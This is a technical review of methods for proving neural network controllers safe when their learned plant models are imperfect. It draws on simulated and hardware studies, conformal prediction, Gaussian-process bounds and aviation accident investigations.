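Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained neural controllers for a simulated car and simulated drones so that a verifier could prove them safe. Training starts with a single step and adds another each time the verifier confirms safety or training reaches a limit on rounds. The training loss includes a penalty whenever the verifier's box overlaps an obstacle. The method also stores starting regions that came close to the unsafe set, so that later training does not undo earlier progress. If some starting states still fail after training, Wu and colleagues train extra controllers for those states alone.

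Each plant model was a network with two small hidden layers:

| Task | Neurons per layer | Steps proved safe | Best of five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its lane | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 10 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 16 | 15 | 4 |

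The proofs assume the network is the plant and contain no term for model error. Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million starting states per task and found no violation over 500 steps. By the 3/n rule, this puts the failure rate below about one in three million, but only for the loop they sampled. They report no separate test on the equations the networks replaced.

The drones' time step is 0.02 s, so the proofs cover 1 s of flight in two dimensions and 0.3 s in three. Model errors have little time to grow in such short flights. If the model's acceleration is off by a constant 0.5 m/s² and feedback does not correct the error, the predicted position is off by 2 cm after 0.3 s and by 25 m after the full 500 steps, or 10 s.

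The training method may favour optimistic errors. It adjusts the controller until the boxes computed for one particular network avoid the obstacles, and Wu and colleagues attribute the tighter boxes partly to the controller being tailored to that network. Some of the resulting margin may exist only in the model, as it may when one picks the best of many controllers. Running the finished controllers on the original equations would be an easy way to check.

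The barrier functions of Mazouz and colleagues leave the same gap, because they allow only for random noise.

### Proofs with an allowance for model error

Gupta and Hwang do allow for model error, with a margin of three standard deviations of the model's validation errors, and they check their verdicts against the true equations of a simulated plant. They tested the method on a ground robot that had to get past two obstacles. They trained three models, on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, and three controllers for each model.

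For all nine controllers, the reachable set touched an obstacle both when computed with the model and its allowance and when computed with the true equations, so all nine verdicts were right. A tenth controller, for a simulated aircraft, also failed. The method never declared a controller safe from every starting state, so the study cannot show how often such a declaration would have been false.

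The backward calculation provides a partial test because it marks some starting states as safe. Gupta and Hwang compared those states with sampled trajectories of the true plant. The match was best for the model trained on only 300 samples, and the models trained on more had small errors, possibly because the allowance shrank as the standard deviation of the validation errors fell, by about two thirds from the smallest training set to the largest. Gupta and Hwang relate the errors to how conservative the allowance is, but they don't count the starting states the method wrongly marked as safe. For the aircraft, the error was pessimistic, since the marked set was smaller than the true safe set.

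The ground robot is also an easy plant to learn. Its state is just its position, and the controller sets its speed and direction directly, so the model doesn't have to account for inertia.

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu ran their controllers in the same simulated environments they had learned the models from. Their system, VELM, has a neural controller, but its plant model is a formula rather than a network. VELM looks for a formula made of arithmetic, sines and cosines that fits the recordings, then adds an error band as wide as the formula's largest error on those recordings.

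A verifier cannot easily handle the neural controller over a whole task, so VELM trains a simpler, linear controller to imitate it and computes the linear controller's reachable set. A shield then checks each of the neural controller's commands. If the predicted next state, including the error band, might lie outside the verified set, the shield substitutes the linear controller's command. VELM learns a new formula whenever the plant leaves the error band.

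On ten simulated tasks, VELM had almost no violations after its first controller. It had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that uses a neural plant model. Wang and Zhu plot the violations as curves without listing the counts. Their theorem rules out violations as long as the plant stays within the error band, so each violation after the first controller was a small case of false assurance.

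The comparison doesn't show that formulas are safer than networks, because SPICE also approximates its model by a linear one and looks only about five steps ahead. VELM also had two advantages that it would lack on many real plants. Its first controller issued random commands without a shield, so the recordings could include dangerous states that a careful operator would avoid. Several of the tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, also follow equations made of the same operations that VELM searches. Those operations don't include a maximum or an if-then rule, so no formula VELM can find will represent an actuator limit or an impact exactly.

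A second theorem covers a plant that occasionally leaves the band. If this happens with probability below δ at each step, the state after t steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.001, this bound is only 82% after 200 steps, and raising it to 99% would require δ = 0.00005. δ must bound the probability for every state and command, not just on average over the recordings.

All of these tests were simulated, and more recent work does not supply the missing hardware test. Cao and Bansal's hardware trials involved no proof, and Abuduweili and Liu's 40 controllers failed on a simulated plant. However, there is a hardware trial that counted crashes for controllers verified on a hand-written model.

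### A racing car in a hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified neural controllers for a small autonomous racing car that drives at up to 2.4 m/s through a hallway with a right-angled turn. The car's only sensor is a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The team wrote equations for the car's motion and a geometric rule for calculating each beam's length from the car's position and the walls. The controller receives 21 beam lengths and sets the steering ten times a second.

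The team tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide would never come within 0.3 m of a wall during seven seconds. To keep the boxes small, they cut the strip into slices and ran the verifier on each one separately. The verifier succeeded for 10 of 12 controllers. For the other two, it had not finished after ten hours, even with slices 1 mm wide.

Each controller, trained with either the DDPG or the TD3 algorithm, then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. It drove ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered.

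| Controllers | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 verified, trained with DDPG | 5 of 40 runs | 26 of 40 runs |
| 6 verified, trained with TD3 | 5 of 60 runs | 10 of 60 runs |
| 2 not verified, trained with DDPG | 1 of 20 runs | 12 of 20 runs |

The verified controllers therefore crashed in 10% of their runs with the surfaces covered and in 36% with them uncovered, although the proofs ruled out crashes. The proved property may have failed more often, because Ivanov and colleagues counted only runs in which the car hit a wall, not those in which it came within 0.3 m of one.

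They blame the lidar, because a beam that hits a reflective surface can bounce away, and the sensor then reports open space. The geometric rule is optimistic because it leaves out this case and predicts that the controller will detect a wall that the real sensor can miss.

The evidence for this explanation is good. Covering the surfaces removed almost three quarters of the verified controllers' crashes, and the team traced the remaining crashes to lidar faults too. They also repeated the simulations with five lidar beams missing at random near the corner. Two DDPG controllers that had completed zero and four of their ten runs in the uncovered hallway were safe in 24% and 51% of these simulated runs. Two TD3 controllers that had each completed nine of ten were safe in 75% and 83%.

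The trial doesn't completely rule out the equations of motion as a source of error. They leave out sideways slip, though the team saw no significant loss of accuracy from this at such low speeds. To isolate errors in the equations, the team would have had to give the controllers perfect distance readings on the real car.

Passing verification did little to predict which controllers would cope with the uncovered hallway. One verified controller crashed in all ten runs, while one whose verification never finished crashed in only two. The slice width a controller needed to pass was more informative. The three verified controllers that needed 2 mm slices crashed in 18 of 30 runs, compared with 18 of 70 for the seven that passed with 5 mm slices. Ivanov and colleagues think a controller that needs narrow slices reacts strongly to small changes in its inputs, which would also make it vulnerable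 to missing beams. But all three controllers that needed 2 mm slices were trained with DDPG, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

Once the team knew about the fault, they could reproduce it in simulation, but their existing algorithms could not train a controller to withstand it.

### A proved rule for highway driving

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) compared a proof with a simulator instead of a real car. They started from a written specification of highway driving. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, they proved that a car will never hit the one in front, however long the trip, if its controller obeys a rule that lists the accelerations allowed in each situation.

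The rule assumes the worst wherever the specification leaves a range. The controlled car may get only the weakest braking that the specification guarantees, b, while the car in front may brake with the greatest possible deceleration, B. If the controlled car keeps its speed v until its next decision, at most T seconds later, the gap to the car in front must exceed

vT + v²/2b − v₀²/2B,

where v₀ is the speed of the car in front. For example, if both cars drive at 20 m/s, with T = 0.5 s, b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must exceed 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 m.

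Prebet and colleagues then trained a neural controller in highway-env, the simulator supplied with the specification, and checked it against the rule. The controller broke the rule in 14,917 regions of the state space. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. The car could have avoided all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic by braking.

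They also tested the controller from 1,000 random starting states in which a safe response was still possible. The car in front braked hard, and the controlled car had only its weakest guaranteed braking. The controller crashed in 996 runs. It never crashed when a monitor replaced its forbidden commands with safe ones, or when a shield made it choose its highest-ranked action among those the rule allows.

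The team trained a second controller in traffic where other cars often braked hard. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car. But the verifier found 11,059 regions in which the controller broke the rule, and simulations started from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.3%, and the verifier searched for the states that random runs rarely reach.

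Prebet and colleagues traced many of the faults to differences between the specification and the simulator:

| Specification | Simulator | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The car may get only its weakest guaranteed braking | Braking always has full force | The controller learns to brake too late |
| The car in front may brake hard at any time | It rarely does | The controller seldom experiences an emergency |
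| The "brake" command slows the car | By default, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s | A car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s speeds up towards 15 m/s |
| Motion is continuous | Motion advances in short time steps | Some simulated crashes are not real |

The team found the third difference before training and switched to a setting in which the command brakes directly. They found the fourth because the second controller's test cases included 221 crashes that happened even when the car made an emergency stop, although the proof rules out such crashes. These crashes depended on the length of the simulator's time steps, and an example disappeared with shorter steps. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after 40 m. A simulator that takes ten steps a second and moves the car at its old speed during each step gives 41 m, so a car that really stops half a metre behind a stationary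 one appears to hit it. In almost all of these test cases, however, the neural controller's own choice still caused a crash with shorter steps.

The first two differences made the simulator optimistic, but the time steps could make it pessimistic. It would therefore have been a mistake to trust the simulator because it had once overstated a danger.

Prebet and colleagues treated their proved model as correct and the simulator as wrong, which they acknowledge is not always justified, so the study doesn't show that the rule is safe on a road. The monitor also depends on the brakes delivering a deceleration of at least b. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s² in the example above, the car needs a gap of 35 m, but the rule still permits 25 m.

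### Accidents in which a model left something out

Official aircraft accident investigations describe similar problems with conventional engineering models. These models were not neural networks, and the investigations concern design and training, not formal proofs.

The case closest to the theory is the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that needs constant computer control because it is unstable in pitch. Besides the prototype lost in 1989, a production aircraft crashed during a display over Stockholm in 1993. The Swedish investigators blamed the 1993 crash on the control system's strong amplification of stick commands together with the pilot's large, rapid stick movements. The commands required the control surfaces to move faster than their rate limit, so the surfaces lagged behind, which acted like extra delay in the control loop.

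According to the investigators of the 1993 crash, the manufacturer and the customer knew that such stick movements could cause growing oscillations, but considered them too unlikely to warn the pilots. The crash therefore does not show that the engineers' model lacked the limit. Their error was closer to the statistical mistake of underestimating how often a rare regime would occur.

A simulator contributed more directly to the loss of American Airlines Flight 587, which crashed in New York in 2001 after its tail fin broke off. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the first officer's unnecessary and excessive rudder inputs had overloaded the fin. It named the sensitive rudder controls and parts of the airline's training programme as contributing factors. One simulator exercise briefly suppressed the effect of the controls so that the aircraft would roll steeply. The Board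 concluded that this could have taught the first officer to use control inputs that have a very different effect in flight. The simulator was optimistic in this report's sense, because it made large rudder inputs look weaker than they are.

Airline training simulators also did not have to reproduce full stalls accurately, though pilots needed to practise them. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. In 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people, after its captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls. The Safety Board did not list the simulator among the causes, but it recommended minimum standards for how faithfully simulators model fully developed stalls, including a comparison with flight-test data and a warning when the simulator leaves the range its data support. In 2016, the US Federal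 Aviation Administration adopted new simulator standards that cover full stalls, icing and recovery from extreme attitudes.

In these cases, people relied on models outside the conditions the models represent, and regulators treated this as a safety problem. The cases cannot show how often people rely on learned models in the same way, because investigators study accidents and not the many flights on which an incomplete model did no harm.

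No public accident investigation appears to have traced a crash to a neural plant model that had passed a safety proof. This is weak evidence that such proofs are safe to rely on. The published proofs described here cover small simulated problems, so few such systems are probably in service, which leaves few chances for an accident. Suppose that widespread false assurance would have had only a 2% chance of causing a traceable public accident by now. Not seeing one would then reduce the odds that false assurance is common by only 2%.

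Investigators might also miss the cause. To find it, they would need the exact version of the learned model, the assumptions of the proof and a recording detailed enough to compare the model's predictions with the plant's actual behavior. Without these, they could easily attribute the crash to a sensor, a brake or the driver. Ivanov and colleagues could separate a sensor fault from other causes because they had the model, the controllers and the lidar scans, and could run the same car again.

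## Methods that bound model error, and what each assumes

The proofs for the racing car did not account for lidar beams that bounce away from the sensor. An engineer can account for model error, as Gupta and Hwang do, by having the verifier prove safety for the learned model's prediction g(x, u) plus any error d up to a limit ε. The proof also holds for the plant if the plant never differs from g by more than ε at the states and commands the control loop can reach.

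If the error bound ε is too small, the analysis can still give false assurance. Suppose the loop follows xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + d, where d is the model error, and starts at zero. With ε = 0.05, the calculated range of x is ±0.5, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. But if the actual error can reach 0.15, x can approach 1.5.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, prove safety in this way for loops that run forever. They look for a limit on the neural controller's inputs and a limit on its commands that meet two conditions. Inputs within their limit must produce commands within theirs, and in the linear plant model, those commands must keep the inputs within their limit even under the worst permitted error and disturbance. On a cart that balances a pole, the method did five times better than one that uses only the controller's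 Lipschitz constant. The hard part of applying it to learned models is over-approximating the modelling error from data. Wang and colleagues say the method works for these models if the engineer can do this.

### A network certified against known equations

When engineers have equations for the plant that are too complicated for a verifier, they can train a network to imitate the equations and prove a bound on the network's error. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) alternates between two programs, a learner and a certifier. The learner fits the network to sample states. The certifier is an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist. It searches the whole region of interest for a state at which the network's error exceeds ε. If it finds such a state, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If it proves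 that there is none, ε is a valid bound on the network's error relative to the equations throughout that region.

In the gripper example, a certifier that has the gripper's equations would return a position on the steep rise in force that the samples missed, and the learner would then have a sample there.

Abate and colleagues prove that every trajectory of the equations inside the region is also a possible trajectory of the network with errors of up to ε, so a safety proof for the network with these errors also applies to the equations. The method performed about as well as a leading verification tool for nonlinear equations, and it also handled equations with unlimited slopes, which that tool could not. Model size remains a problem for the whole field, since the largest model in its annual competition had seven variables.

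The guarantee bounds the network's error relative to the equations, so somebody still has to establish that the equations describe the plant. If the equations give a deceleration of 8 m/s² on every road, so will the certified network. The guarantee also depends on the region checked. For the plant with the actuator limit and u = −2x, the certifier would confirm that the linear model has no error while |x| is below 0.5. If the engineer extended the region to |x| = 2, the certifier would find an error of 3, because the command at x = 2 is −4 and the actuator delivers −1. It would miss this error if the equations left out the limit.

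### Gaussian processes and assumed smoothness

When the plant's equations are unknown, bounding the model's error between samples requires an assumption about how sharply the plant's response can change. The simplest is a Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope of the response. The largest slope in clean recordings tends to underestimate this constant.

Gaussian processes need a similar constant. They predict a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) using a kernel, a function that specifies how similar the plant's responses should be at two inputs a given distance apart. The bound has the form

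|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), where β = B + a term for measurement noise.

B is an upper limit on the norm of f, which grows with the size of f and with how rapidly f varies compared with what the kernel favours. The choice of B greatly affects the error bound. With one noiseless sample and a common kernel, σ is 0.47 at a distance of half the kernel's length scale from the sample. If B is 10, the bound there is ±4.7. An engineer who instead sets β to 2 gets ±0.94.

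For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the samples lie but not on the measured values. Between two samples, σ is the same whether a gripper's recorded force jumps from 0 to 1 or is always zero. Engineers often refit the kernel to the measurements, which lets the jump affect σ, but the bound above assumes a kernel chosen beforehand.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured what happens when engineers guess these constants. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller's settings by trying them on the real machine. The unknown function is now the machine's performance at each setting, and a setting is unsafe if its performance is below a threshold. SafeOpt computes a lower bound on the performance of untried settings and tries only those whose bound is above the threshold. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation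 used a rule of thumb for β, such as 2, 3 or 4. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times per method on one synthetic function:

| How the engineer sets β | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| From theory, with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| From theory, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |

The test was harsh because the threshold lay only 0.2 standard deviations below the function's mean. If the values were normally distributed, about 42% of the settings would be unsafe. In a broader test on 100 functions with β = 2, the true function left its band in 27% of the data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. According to the paper, the samples came from only a quarter of the range on which the team checked the band, so many of the violations may lie where there were no data.

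In practice, nobody knows the true norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a limit on it from what they usually know about a machine. Guessing a very large limit can make the band so wide that the algorithm stops exploring.

Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring performance y at setting x₀, the algorithm may try setting x if

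y − E − L|x − x₀| ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. If L and E are valid, every trial is safe with certainty. L is easier to relate to physics than a norm, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations. But if the simulator understates how sharply performance falls, L will be too small. They advise against estimating L from trials, because each of those trials would already have to be safe.

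Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from data. They generate 1,000 random functions that all fit the measurements and set the bound B near the largest of their norms. B was too low in 2 of 200 synthetic tests, or 1%, while their settings allow 10%. They also tuned two gains of a controller that balances a real pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The controller improved considerably over 30 iterations, with no unsafe trials. Thirty safe trials would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10% even if the trials were independent, which they were not.

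The proof assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior. They built the 200 test functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the low failure rate is only weak evidence about a machine with an abrupt limit.

They also expect behaviour to be least smooth in the unsafe areas, and give the system xₖ₊₁ = axₖ as an example. Over 100,000 steps, a deviation shrinks to 0.005% of its size when a = 0.9999 but grows 22,000-fold when a = 1.0001. Their algorithm therefore estimates separate norms for small neighbourhoods, which lets it explore faster where the function is smooth. But a norm estimated mostly from safe trials is most likely to be too low at the edge of the safe area.

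### Enlarging the disturbance until every recording fits

Lützow and Althoff identify models using reachset conformance, which replaces the smoothness assumption with a fit to whole runs. The engineer adds adjustable disturbances to the model, and software looks for the smallest ones that make the model's reachable set contain every recorded run.

For the braking car, the model can allow any deceleration between 8 − w and 8 m/s² and any delay between 0.1 and 0.1 + τ seconds. If every recorded run is on a dry road, w and τ are zero, and the verifier certifies braking at 30 m. One run on the slippery patch raises w to 2 m/s² and τ to 0.2 s. The worst stopping distance is then 39.3 m, so the proof correctly fails. This sensitivity to a single run is an advantage over an average error, which one run barely changes. But if 1% of runs meet the patch, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded runs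 all miss it, leaving w and τ at zero.

Under fixed conditions, the engineer can bound the probability that the fit fails to cover the next run. If she fits one number to n runs, and the next run is comparable, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to require the largest value. The next run therefore requires more than the fitted value with probability at most 1/(n + 1). If she fits several numbers and the fitting problem is convex, the average probability is at most the number of fitted values divided by n + 1. With w and τ fitted to 100 runs in such a problem, that is about 2%. These bounds no longer apply if a new controller or a change of season makes the next run no longer comparable to the earlier ones.

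The form of the disturbance can also be optimistic. An engineer who adds a constant disturbance to the output assumes that the error does not depend on how fast the commands change. For the plant with two unmodelled lags, a disturbance of 0.5% of the output covers the error in recordings with slow commands, but not the much larger error at the frequency where the plant's loop oscillates.

One sensor fault can enlarge the disturbances as much as a real danger can, so engineers have a good reason to clean the data first, but cleaning can also remove runs that show a real danger. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan trained glucose models on nightly recordings from 17 patients. They discarded every night on which a patient had low glucose and took sugar to treat it, presumably because the model has no input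 for sugar. A bound fitted to the remaining nights can't reflect how low glucose fell on the discarded ones.

The method has been applied to industrial test cases, including the brake system of Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, but engineers still have to decide which runs to record.

### Conformal prediction

For conformal prediction, the engineer computes the size of the model's error on each of n held-out samples. She sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

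k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and α is the failure rate she accepts. If the next sample comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 errors. It therefore stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. This works for any model and any distribution of errors.

For the braking model, take 999 samples, of which about ten lie on the slippery patch with an error of 2 m/s²:

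| Required probability | Position in the sorted list | Bound on the deceleration error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950th | 0 |
| 99% | 990th | 0 or 2 m/s², with roughly equal chances |
| 99.9% | 999th (the largest) | 2 m/s² |

The 95% bound holds on average, but it fails every time the car is on the patch, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

If a proof covers 50 steps and each has its own 95% bound, the plant may exceed at least one bound in far more than 5% of runs. The engineer can use a 99.9% bound at each step, which keeps the total failure rate to at most 5% but takes at least 999 samples per step. Or she can score each run by its largest error and apply the rule to those scores, one per run.

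Dutta and colleagues used quantile networks, which are related but lack the conformal correction. One network predicts a value that glucose should rarely fall below, and another predicts a value it should rarely exceed. The controller chooses insulin doses that keep the lower prediction above 70 mg/dL. In 2,580 simulations, glucose was in the normal range 73% of the time, and the rate of low-glucose incidents was 2%. In some of these simulations, however, another network trained on data from the same nights simulated the patient, so it could easily share the errors of the controller's networks.

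*Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting vehicle motion in which a network predicts steering and acceleration, a physical model converts them into a path, and conformal prediction supplies the error margin. The physical model excludes paths no car could follow, but the margin still depends on future traffic resembling the recorded traffic.

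Several extensions relax this requirement. Weighted conformal prediction weights each held-out error by how common its conditions will be in service relative to the recordings. Suppose the patch makes up 20% of the road in winter, compared with 1% in the recordings. Each patch sample then has a weight of 20 and each dry sample a weight of 0.81, and the 95% bound rises from 0 to 2 m/s². The engineer needs to know these ratios, and the recordings must include samples from the patch, because otherwise there are no patch errors to weight.

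A cruder extension assumes only that the change in conditions alters the probability of any event by at most ρ. To keep 95% coverage, the engineer needs a bound with 95% + ρ coverage on the old data. If ρ is 4%, she needs the 99% bound. In the winter example ρ is 19%, so the required coverage exceeds 100% and no finite bound suffices.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. After each prediction, it updates the working failure rate αₜ by

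αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches α under any conditions. But the misses come first. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the car has to miss five times on the patch before αₜ drops below 1% and the bound rises to 2 m/s². At ten predictions a second, it travels almost 10 m in that time. A proof completed before the drive also can't use a bound that changes during it.

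### Checking predictions while the plant runs

An engineer can also compare each prediction with what the plant does next. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) use a theorem prover to derive two checks from a model's equations. One tests whether the observed motion fits the equations, and the other whether a command is safe according to the model.

Detecting a mismatch helps only if the plant can still avoid the danger. In the braking example, the car needs 39.3 m to stop on the patch, so it would have to start braking 9.3 m, or about 0.47 s, earlier than it does. The mismatch first appears 0.1 s after the brake command, when the model predicts that the brakes will take effect and they don't. That is more than half a second too late, and the brakes are already fully on. For the plant with the actuator limit, starting at x = 1.1 produces a mismatch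 immediately, but no command can bring x back.

The check also needs a tolerance, or noise would set it off constantly. If it runs ten times a second and ignores speed errors below 0.1 m/s, braking at just over 7 m/s² instead of 8 never triggers it. Yet this weaker braking can lengthen the stopping distance by up to 3.6 m, more than the 3 m margin of the original proof. Adding up the errors over several steps would reveal the difference, but that also takes time.

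Cao and Bansal's tomato-throwing trials on hardware suggest that a warning can come early enough, because the arm can often still correct a throw while the dustpan is moving. Whether a check helps therefore depends on how long the plant can still recover after the first visible mismatch.

### Acting safely under every model that still fits

The alternative is to start cautiously and loosen the restrictions as evidence arrives. Fulton and Platzer give the learner a list of possible models and allow only commands that are safe under all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the learner removes that model from the list. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never becomes unsafe if the initial list includes an accurate model. They tested the method in simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to acceleration commands. Over 1,000 training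 episodes, the method had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method.

With both a dry-road and a slippery-road model, the braking car must initially allow 39.3 m to stop. Gentle braking cannot rule out either model, because the car can decelerate at 2 m/s² on either road, so only hard braking distinguishes them. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version of the method that deliberately chooses safe commands that rule out models. Here, the car could brake hard briefly while still far from any obstacle.

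After hard braking on a dry stretch, the learner removes the slippery model and permits stopping distances of 27 m. If the car then reaches the patch, it is no longer safe. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that one model is accurate for the whole drive, because neither model is. A model in which any stretch may be slippery would satisfy the theorem, but driving on dry road would never rule it out, so the car would always have to allow 39.3 m. In an example with an intersection followed by a pedestrian crossing, Fulton and Platzer restore the full list of models at the start of each subtask. An engineer could do the same whenever the road surface might change, if she has a way to know when that is.

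*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from a list to a continuous range containing all dynamics within a Gaussian process's bounds. Each plan must obey the safety limits and return to a known safe set under every one of these dynamics. To learn quickly, the planner also picks a plan that would reach an informative state under at least one of them. The plant then either reaches that state or departs from the prediction, and both outcomes are informative.

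They prove that the system stays safe with high probability throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time, without resets. They demonstrate the method on car racing and drone flight. The proof requires known limits on the norm, the Lipschitz constants and the noise, so the critique by Fiedler and colleagues applies here too. The range of possible dynamics also only shrinks, so if too small a limit on the norm excludes the real dynamics after ten measurements, later data cannot bring them back.

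### Tests that look for optimism

Some tests target optimistic errors directly. The simplest keeps the sign of the error and looks at it near the limit. For the plant with the actuator limit, an engineer could start from increasing values of x and compare how long the state takes to fall to 0.5:

| Starting value of x | Time predicted by the linear model | Time on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.18 s | 0.22 s |
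| 0.90 | 0.59 s | 1.61 s |
| 0.99 | 0.68 s | 3.91 s |
| 1.10 | 0.79 s | never |

The error is optimistic in every row and grows rapidly towards the limit, so she has a clear warning at 0.9, where the plant still recovers.

For a plant with random variation, an engineer can score each run by its predicted safety margin minus its real one, so that a positive score means the model was optimistic, and apply the conformal rule to these signed scores. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a one-sided 95% bound is 16% smaller than a two-sided one, because it does not have to cover pessimistic errors. She should select runs by their predicted margin, since the verifier uses that margin to accept a controller. If she instead selects runs in which the plant came close to the limit, she will tend to pick those in which random variation reduced the real margin, and a model with balanced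 errors can look optimistic. Few runs may have a predicted margin near the limit. If only 20 of 1,000 do, and none has an optimistic error, the true rate of optimistic errors in such runs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Another approach is to search for failures. Wang and colleagues developed an attack that chooses disturbances to push a neural control loop towards its limits. Their attack and a search by Prebet and colleagues both found weaknesses that exhaustive random simulation missed. However, both searches used a model or a simulator, so they could not find failures that it left out.

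Each trial on the plant itself takes time and may damage hardware. If 1% of the possible manoeuvres fail, 100 random trials find at least one failure with probability 63%. A search that moves towards smaller measured margins can do better if the margin shrinks gradually, but not if the failure comes from an isolated patch of ice, because the margins measured elsewhere don't indicate where the patch is. Starting from manoeuvres that the model predicts to be dangerous is also a poor way to find optimistic errors, because these occur where the model predicts safety.

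### Approaching the limit under protection

Engineers can make failures on the plant less damaging with foam obstacles, tethers or a backup controller, then approach the limit in steps. Suppose a test track is as slippery as the patch, and a foam obstacle stands 30 m from where the car starts to brake. The engineer knows that 10 m/s is safe and raises the speed by the largest step that the LoSBO rule permits. She takes L from the learned model, in which each extra 1 m/s reduces the final margin by at most 2.74 m at speeds up to 21.1 m/s.

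| Test speed | Distance left when the car stops |
|---|---|
| 10.0 m/s | 18.7 m |
| 16.8 m/s | 1.4 m |
| 17.3 m/s | none: the car touches the foam at 1.6 m/s |

L was too small, because the plant's margin falls by up to 3.2 m per m/s near the limit. With L = 3.2, every test would have ended short of the foam. Even with the optimistic L, the impact is far milder than the 10.6 m/s impact of a first test at 20 m/s. The margins measured in the tests at 10 and 16.8 m/s also differ from the model's predictions of 22.8 and 10.7 m, so a careful engineer would stop before the third test.

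This procedure works because the margin shrinks smoothly as speed increases and because the track was deliberately made slippery. Engineers still have to decide which surfaces, loads, temperatures and worn parts to test.

### The price of caution

A valid bound can make a controller slow. At 30 m, a bound that covers the patch lowers the permitted speed from 21.1 to 17.3 m/s, so the car drives 18% slower everywhere because of 1% of the road. In a toy example by Tokmak and colleagues, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt stayed safe with an assumed norm of 25 but didn't find the best setting within the available trials, and it ran unsafe trials with an assumed norm of 1. The method of Prajapat and colleagues also can't discover a safe way of operating that is reachable only through unsafe ones.

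With the settings that Tokmak and colleagues used, their theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that all trials in a tuning campaign are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 89%. An engineer who relied on the theorem alone would have to accept that up to 11% of campaigns might include an unsafe trial. She could reduce the part of this risk that comes from the norm to 0.1% by generating about 6,600 random functions and choosing the norm bound B closer to the largest of their norms. This takes more computing time and slows exploration, and it does not help if the machine's real response is unlike any of the random functions.
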